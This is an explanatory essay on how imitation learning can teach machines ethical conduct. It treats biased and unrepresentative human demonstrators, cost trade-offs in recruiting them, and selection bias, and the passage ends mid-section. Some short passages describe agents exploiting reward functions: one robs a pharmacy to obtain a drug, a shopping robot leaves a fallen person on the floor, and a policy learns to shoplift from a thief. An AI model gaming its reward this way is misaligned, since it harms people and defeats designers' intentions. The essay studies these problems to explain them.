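# Biased and Suboptimal Human Demonstrations in Learning Ethical Behaviour by Imitation

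## Learning right conduct by copying people

Imitation learning is a family of methods for training an artificial agent, such as a robot or a chatbot, on records of how others have behaved. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) defines it as learning how to act by observing and imitating one or more "proficient agents", whom the field calls experts and who are usually people. Engineers have trained vehicles this way since the 1980s, and some researchers have since proposed using it to teach ethics. They hope that if most people behave decently most of the time, an agent that imitates them will behave decently too.

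But people also take wrong turnings and hurry past strangers, and the few whose behaviour is used for training may not be representative. How much of this the agent learns depends on the training method.

Wu and Lin (2018), in *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describe a robot that shops in a supermarket, where it has to find items, fetch them and check out at the counter. Along the way it may meet people who need help, such as an elderly customer or a lost child. A robot that is meant to be quick might, on its way to the milk, come across a person who has fallen over.

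A *situation* (called a "state" in the technical literature) is all the information the robot has at a given moment, including where it is, what its basket holds and whether anyone is lying on the floor. An *action* is something the robot can do next, here walking on or stopping to help. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. It is usually written π(a | s), the probability of action a in situation s. A *reward function*, R(s, a), assigns a number to each action in each situation to show how good it is. A *demonstration* is a record of what a person, the *demonstrator*, did in a situation, which the designer uses as an example for the robot to learn from. One trip round the shop produces a long series of these records.

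### Why designers turn to demonstrations

Ordinary reinforcement learning uses no demonstrations. The designer writes the reward function, and the agent learns by trial and error which policy collects the most reward over time. Suppose the robot earns 100 points for delivering the shopping and loses one point for every second it takes. It would lose 60 points by stopping for a minute to help and earn nothing for it, so the highest-scoring policy is to leave the person on the floor. In a starker example from Wu and Lin, an agent tasked with getting a drug robs the pharmacy.

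A designer could fix this by adding 200 points for helping someone who has fallen, but would then need another entry for a lost child and another for a wet floor that somebody should report. Wu and Lin doubt that anyone could list all such cases and assign each a sensible number, and even a serious attempt would take a lot of work. They also point out that ethical judgements depend on circumstances. A robot that earns 200 points for stopping will still stop when a nurse is already helping the person and needs the aisle clear.

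There are also engineering reasons to learn by copying people. In the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) note that an agent may exploit a reward function in ways its designer did not want, and that free exploration can be costly or unsafe. If the shopping robot learned by trial and error, it would have to abandon several injured customers before it learned not to. People can also often show the right behaviour more easily than they can specify it.

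Some norms can be written down. *HAVA* (2025), a proposal for combining different kinds of norm in one agent, expresses legal and safety norms as explicit rules, which a designer can verify. It leaves social norms to machine learning because researchers often consider them too difficult to engineer. "Do not leave without paying" is easy to write as a rule. Copying people looks most attractive for norms that are hard to write this way, such as how long to stay with a shaken stranger.

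### Two ways to learn from a demonstration

*Behavioural cloning* trains a policy to predict the demonstrators' actions directly. Given recorded pairs of situations and actions (s₁, a₁), (s₂, a₂) and so on, training adjusts the policy to maximise the sum of log π(aᵢ | sᵢ), which means giving high probability to whatever the demonstrators did. If the records contain 100 identical encounters with a fallen person and the shoppers stopped in 70 of them, the best-fitting policy stops with probability 0.7. The calculation doesn't include any measure of whether an action is good or bad, so the policy copies the shoppers' habitual detour past the biscuits as well as their kindness.

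*Inverse reinforcement learning* copies people less directly. It infers a reward function from their behaviour and then looks for the policy that maximises it. To keep the inference manageable, designers often assume that the reward is a weighted sum of a few features of what happens. For the robot, these might be the seconds spent and whether it leaves somebody on the floor. The penalty for each second can be set at one point. If a shopper acts on her values and spends 60 seconds helping, her penalty for abandoning the person must be more than 60 points. If on another day she walks past because helping would have taken ten minutes, that penalty must be below 600. Any figure in between fits both observations equally well. More generally, many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, so the algorithms need some further principle for choosing among them.

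Gammelli and colleagues compare the two methods using the example of a driver who shows a robot how to cross a city quickly. Cloning copies particular choices, such as turning right at a certain junction, and can fail at a junction the driver never visited. Inverse reinforcement learning can learn a preference for roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, which also applies to streets outside the demonstrations.

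The methods therefore differ in how they can improve on the demonstrations. A robot that has inferred that shoppers want to save time can plan a shorter route to the milk than any shopper took, because it copies the shoppers' apparent aims rather than their steps. Inferring aims can also do harm. If the inferred reward gives too little weight to the fallen person, the robot will walk past more reliably than the shoppers did. A clone learns only to imitate the recorded behaviour, but it can still do better than its demonstrators in one way, which depends on how it turns probabilities into actions.

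Both methods are in use. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) lists grasping, locomotion and navigation among the skills that robots learn by imitation. Driving, the textbook example above, is one of the oldest applications. The supervised stage of language-model training is behavioural cloning applied to text. People write responses to prompts, and the model learns to predict them piece by piece. The prompt serves as the situation and the response as the demonstration. Inverse reinforcement learning is one of the more common methods in machine ethics research. The systematic review *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics* (Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik, 2024) lists seven papers that use it or a variant, and thirteen that take their ethical standard from the values of human experts.

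### What a clone learns from several people

Most training sets mix the behaviour of several demonstrators without marking who did what. Suppose that Anna stops for a fallen person 90% of the time and Ben 30% of the time, and that each supplies half of the records. A clone cannot tell them apart, so it learns the average, and stops with probability 0.6. This average is the *pooled policy*. Zhan, Tiomkin and Abbeel (2020), in *Preventing Imitation Learning with Adversarial Policy Ensembles*, give the general formula:

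pooled π(a | s) = w₁(s) π₁(a | s) + w₂(s) π₂(a | s) + …

Here πᵢ is the policy of demonstrator i, and wᵢ(s) is the probability that a record of situation s comes from that demonstrator. Because the weights depend on the situation, someone who contributes little data overall can still determine the pooled policy in situations that no one else demonstrates.

A robot can *sample* from the pooled policy, choosing each action at random according to its probability, so that it stops for 60% of the people it finds. Or it can follow the *most-likely-action rule* and always take the most probable action, so that it stops every time.

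If stopping is right, the sampling robot does better than Ben and worse than Anna. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved more generally that for single choices, when every demonstrator contributes equally, the sampler's expected reward is the average of the demonstrators' rewards and so cannot exceed the best demonstrator's. The most-likely-action rule is not subject to this limit because it acts as a majority vote. Here, the vote makes the robot more dependable than Anna.

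The pooled data can also favour not stopping, even if both people behave exactly as before. If Ben supplies three-quarters of the records, the pooled probability of stopping becomes 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.45. The sampling robot becomes somewhat less helpful, and the robot that follows the most-likely-action rule never stops, which is worse than Ben.

This arithmetic covers one choice at a time, but a shopping trip involves hundreds. Zhan and colleagues built an extreme example of what can happen over a sequence of choices. They trained two policies to reach the corner of a ten-by-ten grid, losing a point for every step, and designed the pair so that each would do tolerably well but a clone of the two would not. An optimal policy averages −9 points. The pair averaged −15.27 and the clone −45.18. The clone samples from the mixture of both policies at every step, like a person who switches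 between two sets of directions at each corner. Because the pair was designed to produce this gap, its size is little guide to what would happen in a supermarket, but a pooled policy can clearly do worse than every policy that went into it. Always taking the most likely action does not always solve the problem. *Imitating Unknown Policies via Exploration* (2020) describes how an agent that always picks the most frequent action can get stuck moving left and right between the same two positions.

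Real training may also fail to learn the pooled policy. Robot recordings usually pair each observation with a single action, and with sparse data some models memorise that action instead of learning the spread of possible actions. Chew Chia and H. (2026), in *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies*, reduced the problem in a simulated truck-unloading task by querying the demonstrator several times from the same observation. This is easy with a program but hard with a person in a real situation, such as a shopper who has just found a stranger on the floor.

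### The worries of Wu and Lin

Wu and Lin doubted the natural plan for their supermarket robot, which is to record people shopping ethically and apply inverse reinforcement learning. The recordings would have to show people pursuing the robot's goal, and collecting a large number of them is costly. The data would therefore probably come from a few people, which could bias the ethics the robot learns. Those people also might not act optimally, and Wu and Lin give the example of a person who does not know of a better solution.

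They make these points in a few sentences and measure none of them. As a remedy, they propose learning from the everyday behaviour of many people who are not pursuing the robot's goal. They raised these concerns about inverse reinforcement learning, but the same problems apply to cloning because it starts from the same recordings.

The worry that demonstrations come from only a few people applies to at least some current practice. *JEDI* (2026) describes a method by which robot arms imitate a handful of demonstrations without retraining, and the researchers recorded all the real-world demonstrations themselves. This hardly matters for moving objects around a table. According to the paper's safety discussion, however, such a policy will also follow demonstrations that are wrong or harmful.

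Wu and Lin take another objection from *Value Alignment or Misalignment* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017), which is that some norms depend on what happened earlier. Leaving a shop with a carton of milk is fine after paying and theft before it, but the robot's situation at the door may look the same in both cases. Arnold and colleagues give an example with three situations, in one of which the right action alternates according to where the agent has just been. A reward function that depends only on the present situation and action always has a best policy that does the same thing every time a situation recurs, and in the example any such policy breaks the norms half the time. Adding "has paid" to the description of the situation would solve the milk case. To cover every conceivable norm, though, the description would need the agent's whole history, and then no situation would ever occur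 twice and the robot could not generalise from one to another. Unlike the other worries, this difficulty would remain even if the demonstrators were numerous and faultless. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) reviews later attempts to infer such norms as formulas about sequences of events.

### Two standards inside one word

A demonstration is "not optimal" only relative to some standard, and the shopping robot's demonstrations can be judged by two. The task standard is whether the shopper got the items quickly, and the ethical standard is whether the shopper treated people properly. A demonstrator can fail one of these standards while meeting the other.

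Arnold and colleagues describe a case in which an agent can succeed at its task by acting unethically. In their simulated shop, a trinket costs 30 dollars and is worth 60 to the agent, and the penalty for being caught stealing is 100. Buying the trinket leaves the agent 30 ahead. Stealing it yields 60 minus 100 times the chance of being caught, so theft has the higher expected reward whenever that chance is below 30%. A thief is then acting optimally by the reward, and a robot that learns from the thief's behaviour will learn to shoplift.

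Scheutz and Little consider the opposite case in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*, also using a simulated supermarket. Their method assumes that every demonstrator obeys the norms, but not that every demonstrator is efficient. One may wander on the way to the baskets and another on the way to the checkout. A learner that sees both can combine the more efficient half of each trip and do the task better than either demonstrator, without needing to behave more ethically than they do.

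The two standards can also conflict within a single demonstration. The shopper who spends a minute with the fallen person finishes later than the one who steps around them, so a designer who judges demonstrations only by completion time will give the first shopper a lower rating, even though that shopper behaved better.

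## Why the cost of demonstrations keeps the group of demonstrators small

Recording a new shopper for the supermarket robot costs more than recording another trip by a shopper who already has a camera. The developer has to find the new person, explain the job, supply equipment and check the first recordings. After that, the developer pays for little more than the shopper's time on each trip. A developer who wants as many demonstrations as possible for the money will therefore hire a few people and record many trips by each.

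Wu and Lin expected a small group of demonstrators to bias the robot's ethics but gave no way to estimate by how much. Researchers collecting demonstrations must choose between recruiting another person and recording more demonstrations from someone they have already recruited. Statisticians who plan household surveys face a similar choice between travelling to another village and interviewing more families in the one they have reached, and their formulas apply to demonstrators too.

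### What a new demonstrator costs

Many robot demonstrations come from *teleoperation*, in which a person moves a robot by remote control while a computer records what the robot does and what its cameras see. Potter (2026), in *How to Train Your Robot*, explains that this is expensive because it occupies both a robot and a person, and that only part of the resulting data is useful. A typical station, described in *DROID* (Khazatsky, Pertsch and colleagues, 2024), has a robot arm, three stereo cameras, a virtual-reality headset with controllers for steering the arm, and a laptop, all on a wheeled desk. The project built 18 of them. Prices vary, and *MolmoAct2* (2026), which presents an openly released robot model, describes a two-armed station that costs less than $6,000. Operators can share one robot, but they all have to travel to it.

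New operators also need practice. According to *Closing the Loop in Teleoperation* (2026), novices tend to move more slowly, make more errors and give less stable demonstrations than experts, which is a reason to keep using people who are already skilled. In *Duet* (2026), a project on teaching pairs of robots, the team's most experienced operator made the robot recordings, sometimes with a helper to reset the scene. When the team recorded people working without robots, any demonstrator could manage alone.

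People who write example answers for language models need no robot, but hiring them still has fixed costs. The Chinese news article *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them"; 凤凰网, 2026) follows a writer called Katya who applied to Mercor, which sells training data. An AI system interviewed her, and she signed a contract, agreed to a background check and installed monitoring software. Two days after she started, the project stopped and never resumed. High turnover adds to these costs. *日薪120元，我给机器人当“老师”* ("For 120 yuan a day, I teach robots"; 钛媒体, 2026) reports that some people who record robot data in China leave within a month, and the employer then has to recruit and train again.

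Developers also want many demonstrations of the same task, because robots learn slowly. In *So You Think You Can Scale Up Autonomous Robot Data Collection?*, Mirchandani, Belkhale and colleagues (2024) gave a robot 250 human demonstrations of folding a sock, and it succeeded about 30% of the time. On simpler tasks, they let robots add to the data by practising on their own, which improved performance by around 10%, but they found that collecting a few more human demonstrations was a better use of effort. Giving so many demonstrations can be very repetitive. The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* (2026) describes Fernando Flores, a robot operator who can spend eight hours a day pouring the same cup of coffee.

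### How much a repeated demonstration is worth

Although a thousandth demonstration may still help a system learn to pour coffee, a thousandth demonstration by the same person adds very little to its knowledge of how people treat strangers, because it mostly confirms what that person is like.

Statisticians measure this with the *effective sample size*, which is the number of independent random observations that would carry as much information as the data in hand. If there are n demonstrations in total and each person gives m of them, then

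effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

ρ (rho) is the correlation between demonstrations by the same person. *Optimal design of cluster randomized trials allowing unequal allocation of clusters* (Copas and Hooper, 2021) defines it as the share of total variation that comes from differences between groups. Here, each group is one person's set of demonstrations. Every demonstration counts in full if ρ is 0, because people are then interchangeable. If ρ is 1, each person always does the same thing, so a second demonstration from the same person adds nothing and the effective sample size equals the number of people.

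Suppose half the population stops for a fallen person 90% of the time, like Anna, and half stops 30% of the time, like Ben, the other shopper from the previous section. The average is 60%, so the total variance of a single stop-or-walk-on decision is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Each person's own rate lies 0.3 from the average, so differences between people contribute 0.3² = 0.09. Dividing 0.09 by 0.24 gives ρ = 0.375. If ten people drawn at random from this population each give 100 demonstrations, the 1,000 records are about as informative as 26 independent ones.

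Recording the same ten people for longer would barely help. As m grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of people divided by ρ, which is just under 27 here.

The formula covers only the random error in estimating how a population behaves on average in one kind of situation. It does not correct for bias in who agrees to take part. It also does not measure how well the robot can steer a trolley, and thousands of trips by one careful shopper may be excellent data for learning to steer.

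### The best number of demonstrations per person

Let c₁ be the cost of adding a person and c₂ the cost of one more demonstration by someone already hired. A person who gives m demonstrations costs c₁ + c₂m and contributes m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) to the effective sample size. Dividing the cost by the contribution gives the price of one unit of effective sample size:

c₁ρ + c₂(1 − ρ) + c₁(1 − ρ)/m + c₂ρm

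Only the last two terms depend on m. One falls as m rises, because more demonstrations share the cost of hiring. The other grows, because the developer is paying for repetition. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

m = √((c₁/c₂) × (1 − ρ)/ρ)

Survey planners use the same formula. Pettersson and Sisouphanthong, in *Cost model for an income and expenditure survey*, credit it to the statistician Leslie Kish and apply it to a survey in Laos, where interviewers had to walk for several days to reach some villages. Adding a rural village cost about $149, and adding a household within it cost about $24.

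Suppose a developer has $48,000, each new demonstrator costs $400, each demonstration costs $4, and ρ is 0.2. The best number of demonstrations per person is √(100 × 0.8/0.2) = 20. The table compares this with other ways of spending the same budget.

| People | Demonstrations each | Total demonstrations | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 118 | 1 | 118 | 118 |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 417 |
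| 50 | 140 | 7,000 | 243 |
| 10 | 1,100 | 11,000 | 50 |

Hiring ten people instead of a hundred gives the developer more than five times as many demonstrations, but only about an eighth as much information about how people in general behave. So someone who compares the datasets by total size will prefer the worse one. Collecting only one demonstration from each person is also wasteful, because nearly all the money goes on hiring.

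Ten people would be the best choice in this example only if ρ were about 0.00008, which would make demonstrators nearly interchangeable. That might be almost true for how people lift a milk carton, but it is unlikely for whether they help strangers. For surveys, Pettersson and Sisouphanthong report values of ρ below 0.01 for many demographic questions and as high as 0.2 or 0.3 for some socio-economic ones. Aliaga and Ren (2006), in *Optimal Sample Sizes for Two-stage Cluster Sampling in Demographic and Health Surveys*, found an average of 0.06 across selected indicators from 48 surveys. These figures measure how alike neighbours are. One person's repeated choices may well be more alike, so a developer would need a pilot study to estimate ρ for helping strangers.

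A moderate departure from the best m does limited harm. The Lao survey sampled 15 households in each village. If ρ were 0.2, four or five would have been best, but 15 would still have been 66% as efficient in towns and 75% as efficient in the countryside. The ten-person design in the table, by contrast, is 12% as efficient as the best one. Pettersson and Sisouphanthong also point out that ρ differs between survey questions, so no single m suits them all. Similarly, a group of demonstrators large enough to teach the robot to navigate the aisles may be far too small to teach it when to stop.

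### How many people real datasets contain

The number of demonstrators in robot datasets ranges from ten to more than twelve thousand. In the *Robo-EMG* dataset (2026), which pairs robot movements with the operators' muscle signals, ten people each gave 450 real-robot demonstrations. Khazatsky and colleagues needed 12 months and 50 collectors at 13 institutions to record 76,000 successful demonstrations, or 350 hours.

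Some newer projects have cut the cost of adding a person. *COBALT* (2026) describes a system that lets people control simulated robots from their phones. More than 50 inexperienced operators in nine countries used it to give over 7,500 demonstrations in five days. *MolmoAct2* includes recordings that 377 owners of cheap robot arms shared online. Other projects use no robot and film people at work from their own point of view. *EgoVerse* (2026) pools such recordings from 2,087 people. For *HubEgo-100K*, Amirian, Sprecher and colleagues (2026) asked 12,227 people to wear a phone on their heads while doing their ordinary jobs, and collected 10,124 hours of video.

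None of these projects was designed to record ethical conduct. The last column of the table shows how useful each would be for that purpose if ρ were 0.2 and everyone had contributed equally.

| Source | People | Demonstrations | Average per person | Illustrative effective size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Robo-EMG*, real robots | 10 | 4,500 | 450 | 50 |
| Khazatsky and colleagues | 50 | 76,000 | 1,520 | 249 |
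| *COBALT* | 50+ | 7,500+ | about 150 | 244 |
| *MolmoAct2*, shared recordings | 377 | 38,059 | about 100 | 1,800 |
| *EgoVerse* | 2,087 | 80,000 | about 38 | 9,400 |
| Amirian and colleagues | 12,227 | 72,754 | about 6 | 37,000 |

The dataset from Khazatsky and colleagues has ten times as many demonstrations as *COBALT* but almost the same effective size, because each came from about 50 people. The largest figure is too high, since contributions to that dataset were very uneven. The median contributor recorded 21 minutes, while the average was 50 minutes.

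Wu and Lin's expectation that data will come from a few people therefore no longer holds for all robot data. Developers also have an engineering reason to recruit widely. Amirian and colleagues cite research showing that robots perform better in new places when their training data covers more environments, while extra demonstrations in the same environment soon stop helping. A market is forming around this kind of footage. *In the Race for Robot Training Data* (Shao, 2026) reports that the startup Memories.ai has launched a platform that pays gig workers to film themselves doing physical work, and that its customers include three frontier AI labs.

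### From forty contractors to thousands of professionals

The best-known small group in language-model training is the team of about 40 contractors who helped train InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025), a survey of what AI companies have published about their training data, notes that OpenAI hired them through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. OpenAI screened applicants partly by how well their judgements agreed with those of its own researchers. In Anthropic's early work, also from 2022, people compared answers rather than writing them. Anthropic chose the crowdworkers who were "most prolific", which is a cheap way to get a lot of data from experienced workers.

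The workforce is now much larger and more specialised. Mercor says that about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. Katya's project had several hundred people, who wrote questions that users might ask, an ideal answer to each and a detailed list of criteria for judging answers. Each task took hours. The ideal answers are demonstrations, whereas developers can use the criteria to grade answers that a model has written. Developers also increasingly train models on examples written by models.

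These figures do not show how many people shaped any particular model. Mercor's 30,000 contractors are spread across many projects, and Chalkidis found no information in OpenAI's documents for GPT-4, GPT-4.5 or GPT-5 about how many contractors were used or how they were selected.

Expert labour can be expensive. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were offering civil rights attorneys $400 an hour in October 2026. But pay varies widely. In early December 2026, the median rates that platforms advertised to US residents for work in law, medicine and finance ranged from $24 to $300 an hour, according to *The AI Training Rate Card* by the job board AITraining.jobs.

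A high cost of hiring relative to the cost of each answer favours a small group. High pay alone makes a dataset smaller but does not have this effect. Suppose that a lawyer takes an hour to write an answer and charges $400, that recruiting the lawyer costs another $400, and that ρ is still 0.2. The formula gives a best m of 2. With $48,000, the developer could hire 40 lawyers to write two answers each, for an effective sample size of 67. Hiring ten lawyers to write 11 answers each would produce 110 answers instead of 80, but an effective sample size of only 37.

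### Why ethical demonstrations cost more

The supermarket robot needs to see what people do when someone has fallen over, but most shopping trips don't include a fall. If one trip in a thousand does, the hundred people in the earlier example who made 20 trips each would meet about two fallen strangers in total, and the ten people who made 1,100 trips each would meet about 11. Rarity therefore pushes the developer back towards following a few people for a long time, and even then the $48,000 pays for only about 11 relevant demonstrations.

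Large collections of everyday video do not easily fill the gap, because developers prepare them for teaching manual tasks. Amirian and colleagues keep only the segments in which the contributor's hands are doing the named task, so they would cut the moment when a worker puts down her tools to help a colleague. To protect privacy, they also remove footage of children and most footage of other people's faces. Both rules are reasonable for a dataset about manual skills, but they would exclude a recording of a shopper comforting a lost child. *MolmoAct2* filters idle periods out of the DROID recordings. In a shop, the same filter could delete the moment when someone waits for a slower customer to pass.

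The developer could stage the event by paying an actor to lie on the floor. This adds the actor's wages to every demonstration, and it works only once or twice per shopper, because a shopper who finds a second collapsed stranger in the same week will suspect that the event is staged. The developer then has to pay to recruit a new shopper for almost every demonstration. Other situations, such as a child running into traffic or a customer with a knife, are too dangerous to stage.

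Simulation avoids the danger and makes rare events as frequent as the developer likes. But people in a simulation know that nobody is hurt and that stopping to help will not make them late for work, so they may be more helpful or more careless than in a real shop. Wu and Lin used simulated scenarios and had a program generate the "human" behaviour. In one scenario, the simulated people followed the ethical rules with 95% probability. Generating data this way costs almost nothing, but the data reflects the designers' rules rather than how people actually behaved.

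People may also behave better than usual when they know someone is recording them, which social scientists often call the Hawthorne effect. Suppose wearing a camera raises Ben's rate of stopping from 30% to 60% and leaves Anna's at 90%. The pooled policy then stops 75% of the time instead of 60%. Recruiting more people will not remove this difference if the camera affects them in the same way, because a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of how people act on camera.

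Ben's conduct on camera is the better example if the developer wants the robot to behave well, but it is misleading if the aim is to learn what people ordinarily do. Ben may be stopping to protect his reputation, and an inverse reinforcement learning algorithm that leaves out this motive would overestimate how much he cares about the person on the floor. Contractors who write answers for language models are in a similar position. Katya's computer ran monitoring software, and other workers reviewed the project's output, so the answers may show what the writers thought a reviewer would approve rather than what they would have told a friend.

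The developer could discard the recordings from each person's first few days, while they get used to the camera. If the effect of being filmed wears off, the remaining data would be more natural. But the developer would still have to pay each new person for the discarded days, which is another reason to hire fewer people.

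## How an unrepresentative group shapes the learned conduct

The effective sample sizes in the previous section apply only if the developer picks shoppers at random. In practice, developers take whoever answers the advertisement. Those people may be more patient than other shoppers or have more free time, and advertising again will mostly bring in more people like them.

### Chance error and selection bias

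Suppose a town has a million shoppers, half like Anna, who stops 90% of the time, and half like Ben, who stops 30% of the time, for an average of 60%. A developer picks ten shoppers at random and records each one often enough to learn their habits. She might get seven people like Anna and three like Ben, whose average would be 72%, and the 12-point difference from the town's average would be chance error. The typical size of this error is the standard deviation of people's habits, here 30 percentage points, divided by the square root of the number of people recorded. That gives about 9.5 points for ten people, 3 points for a hundred and 0.3 points for ten thousand.

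Now suppose she asks for volunteers instead, and people like Anna are three times as likely to come forward. About three-quarters of her demonstrators will be like Anna, and the average will be about 75%, whether she recruits a hundred people or ten thousand. The extra 15 points are selection bias, which starts to shrink only when she has recruited so much of the town that willing people like Anna are running out.

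With ten demonstrators, chance error and selection bias are both large, but with ten thousand, nearly all of the error is bias. A standard 95% margin of error doesn't account for that bias. For the ten thousand volunteers, it would be about half a point either way, around an average that is wrong by 15 points. Meng (2018) calls this the Big Data Paradox ("the more the data, the surer we fool ourselves") in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*.

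Real surveys can go wrong in the same way. In 2021, two surveys estimated the share of adults in India who had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares both with figures from the country's vaccination portal. The larger survey, with a median of 25,000 respondents, overestimated this share by 37 percentage points on average, compared with 14 for the smaller one, which had a median of 2,700.

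### Meng's identity

Meng gives an exact formula for the error of a sample average:

sample average − population average = r × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

Here f is the fraction of the population that takes part, and σ is the standard deviation of the trait across the whole population. The term r is the correlation between the trait and taking part, which is coded as 1 for people who take part and 0 for those who don't. If people with more of the trait are more likely to take part, r is positive and the sample average is too high.

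The formula follows from the fact that the gap between the two averages equals the covariance between the trait and taking part, divided by f. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of a yes-or-no variable is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing that standard deviation by f gives the middle term of the formula. The derivation does not depend on how the developer found the participants, so the formula holds for a random sample as well as for a group of friends. In a random sample of a large population, r is almost always tiny.

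If the developer recruits 1% of the town and r is 0.05, the middle term is √99, or about 9.95, and the error is about half of σ. The 10,000 volunteers therefore estimate the average about as accurately as four randomly chosen shoppers, whose typical error would be σ/√4, also half of σ. In general, a random sample of about f/((1 − f)r²) people would be equally accurate.

A correlation of 0.05 is stronger than it sounds. In this town σ is 0.3, so it causes an error of half of σ, or 15 points, the same bias that arose when people like Anna were three times as likely to volunteer. Meng also shows that with two equally common kinds of people and 1% taking part, r cannot exceed about 0.1. It reaches that limit only if every participant is of the same kind, and 0.05 is half of it.

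Weaker selection may be more typical. Using a large survey taken around the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated an r of about −0.005 for saying that one would vote for Donald Trump. At that value, answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, would be about as accurate as 400 random ones. That loses a huge amount of information, but 400 random answers are still quite useful. In the shopping example, an r of 0.005 would mean that people like Anna were about 10% more likely to join than people like Ben. The average would be off by 1.5 points, so the robot would stop for 61.5% of fallen people instead of 60%, a small change in its behaviour.

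The developer cannot find r by studying her demonstrations, because everyone in them took part. She needs information about people who did not, for example from watching shoppers who never saw the advertisement. The identity also assumes that participants behave as they would without a camera, so the effect of wearing one is a source of bias in addition to selection bias.

Sometimes the selection is deliberate. OpenAI screened the InstructGPT contractors partly for agreement with its own researchers, so it selected for the trait that the model would learn. This is a bias only if the contractors were supposed to represent some wider population.

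### How the mix of people can flip a decision

If a share p of the records comes from people like Anna and the rest from people like Ben, the pooled probability of stopping is 0.3 + 0.6p. Raising p by ten percentage points raises the probability that a sampling robot stops by six percentage points.

Under the most-likely-action rule, the same shift usually doesn't change what the robot does. The robot always stops if p is above one-third and never stops if it is below. If p is already close to one-third, replacing two people in a group of a hundred can switch the robot between always stopping and never stopping.

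The table shows the chance that such a robot never stops for a fallen person. Each demonstrator contributes equally and gives enough records to reveal their habits. The last column reverses the earlier bias, so people like Ben are three times as likely to take part, perhaps because people like Anna spend their free time looking after relatives.

| Demonstrators | Random recruitment | People like Ben three times as likely to join |
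|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17% | 78% |
| 100 | less than 0.1% | 97% |
| 1,000 | practically 0% | practically 100% |

A larger group protects the robot against an unlucky draw when recruitment is random, but makes the wrong outcome almost certain when recruitment is biased. In the biased case, the sampling robot would still stop about 45% of the time, whereas the most-likely-action rule turns the same moderate bias into never stopping.

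The robot's behaviour can flip only because Ben and people like him usually walk past. If they stopped 60% of the time, the robot would always stop, whatever mix of people the developer recruited.

### Demonstrators from different groups

At least one study has directly tested whether a system learns different ethical behaviour from different groups of people. In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) recruited 190 White and 110 Latino adults in the United States to play a cooking game. Each player had 60 seconds to make as many onion soups as possible. A second, computer-controlled cook had to walk much further to fetch onions and called for help. The player could pass it an onion, but this left less time to make soup.

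In the first round, Latino players shared an average of 0.24 onions for every soup they delivered, and White players shared 0.14. The researchers then used inverse reinforcement learning to infer one reward function from each group's play. The function from the Latino players weighted sharing more heavily, relative to cooking, and this remained true in six new kitchen layouts.

The researchers also tried the two reward functions in a different task, in which an agent repeatedly chose whether to keep its money or give some to a poorer agent. The agent using the reward function learned from Latino players donated more often. For the transfer to work, the researchers had to specify that an onion and a unit of money are both resources. They did not have people play the donation game, so nobody knows whether Latino and White players would have differed in it. This gives developers a reason to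 be cautious about inverse reinforcement learning, because it can carry a peculiarity of the demonstrators into situations none of them faced.

The difference between the groups was modest. *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, found that gender, age, race and political orientation together explained only 8% of the variation in sharing. Recent experience also affected sharing. In the second round, the players swapped sides, and the computer helped half of them. Those players shared significantly more in the third round than in the first, and by then the difference between Latino and White players was no longer statistically significant. A developer who balanced her demonstrators by race could therefore still end up with an unusually generous or selfish group.

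### Demonstrators from different cities

Driving customs vary by city. In Pittsburgh, drivers often let an oncoming car turn left in front of them when the light goes green. A self-driving car that learned elsewhere to pull away at once will have to brake for the turning car. If a developer pools recordings from many cities without marking where they come from, a single policy has to cover both customs, and it will tend to follow the majority's.

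Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Drive Anywhere*, trained imitation policies on recordings from 11 cities and measured how far each policy's planned path was from the human driver's. Letting the model adapt to the city reduced the average error from 1.16 to 1.09, and further changes to the training objective reduced it to 1.05. We would expect this improvement if training on all the cities together had blurred local differences in driving. But the cities also have different roads, and the recordings came from three datasets that different companies had collected with different equipment, so some of the gain may have had nothing to do with drivers' customs.

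A more recent experiment suggests that the place where a policy practises can matter a great deal, even without new demonstrators. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, took a policy that imitated drivers in Boston and tested it in simulated traffic on Singapore's roads, where people drive on the left. It reached its destination 42% of the time. They then let copies of the policy practise together on a map of Singapore, rewarding them for arriving and penalising them for crashing or leaving the road. Success rose above 90%, and the driving came to resemble that of real Singapore drivers more closely, although the policy had learned from none of them.

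Most of the Boston policy's failures were probably due to the road layout and the side of the road cars drive on, rather than the manners of Boston drivers. But reaching a destination is a poor test of manners, because a car can arrive on time without letting other cars merge.

There is much less evidence for other kinds of robot. *Small but Fair! Fairness for Multimodal Human-Human and Robot-Human Mental Wellbeing Coaching* (2024) reports very little work on bias from machine learning in human-robot interaction. There seem to be no experiments that train the same robot on different groups of demonstrators.

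### Evidence from people who rate answers

Studies of language models are larger, but most ask people to rate answers rather than write them. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person read five answers to prompts about gender and rated them for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. The researchers used a model without safety training so that some answers would be objectionable.

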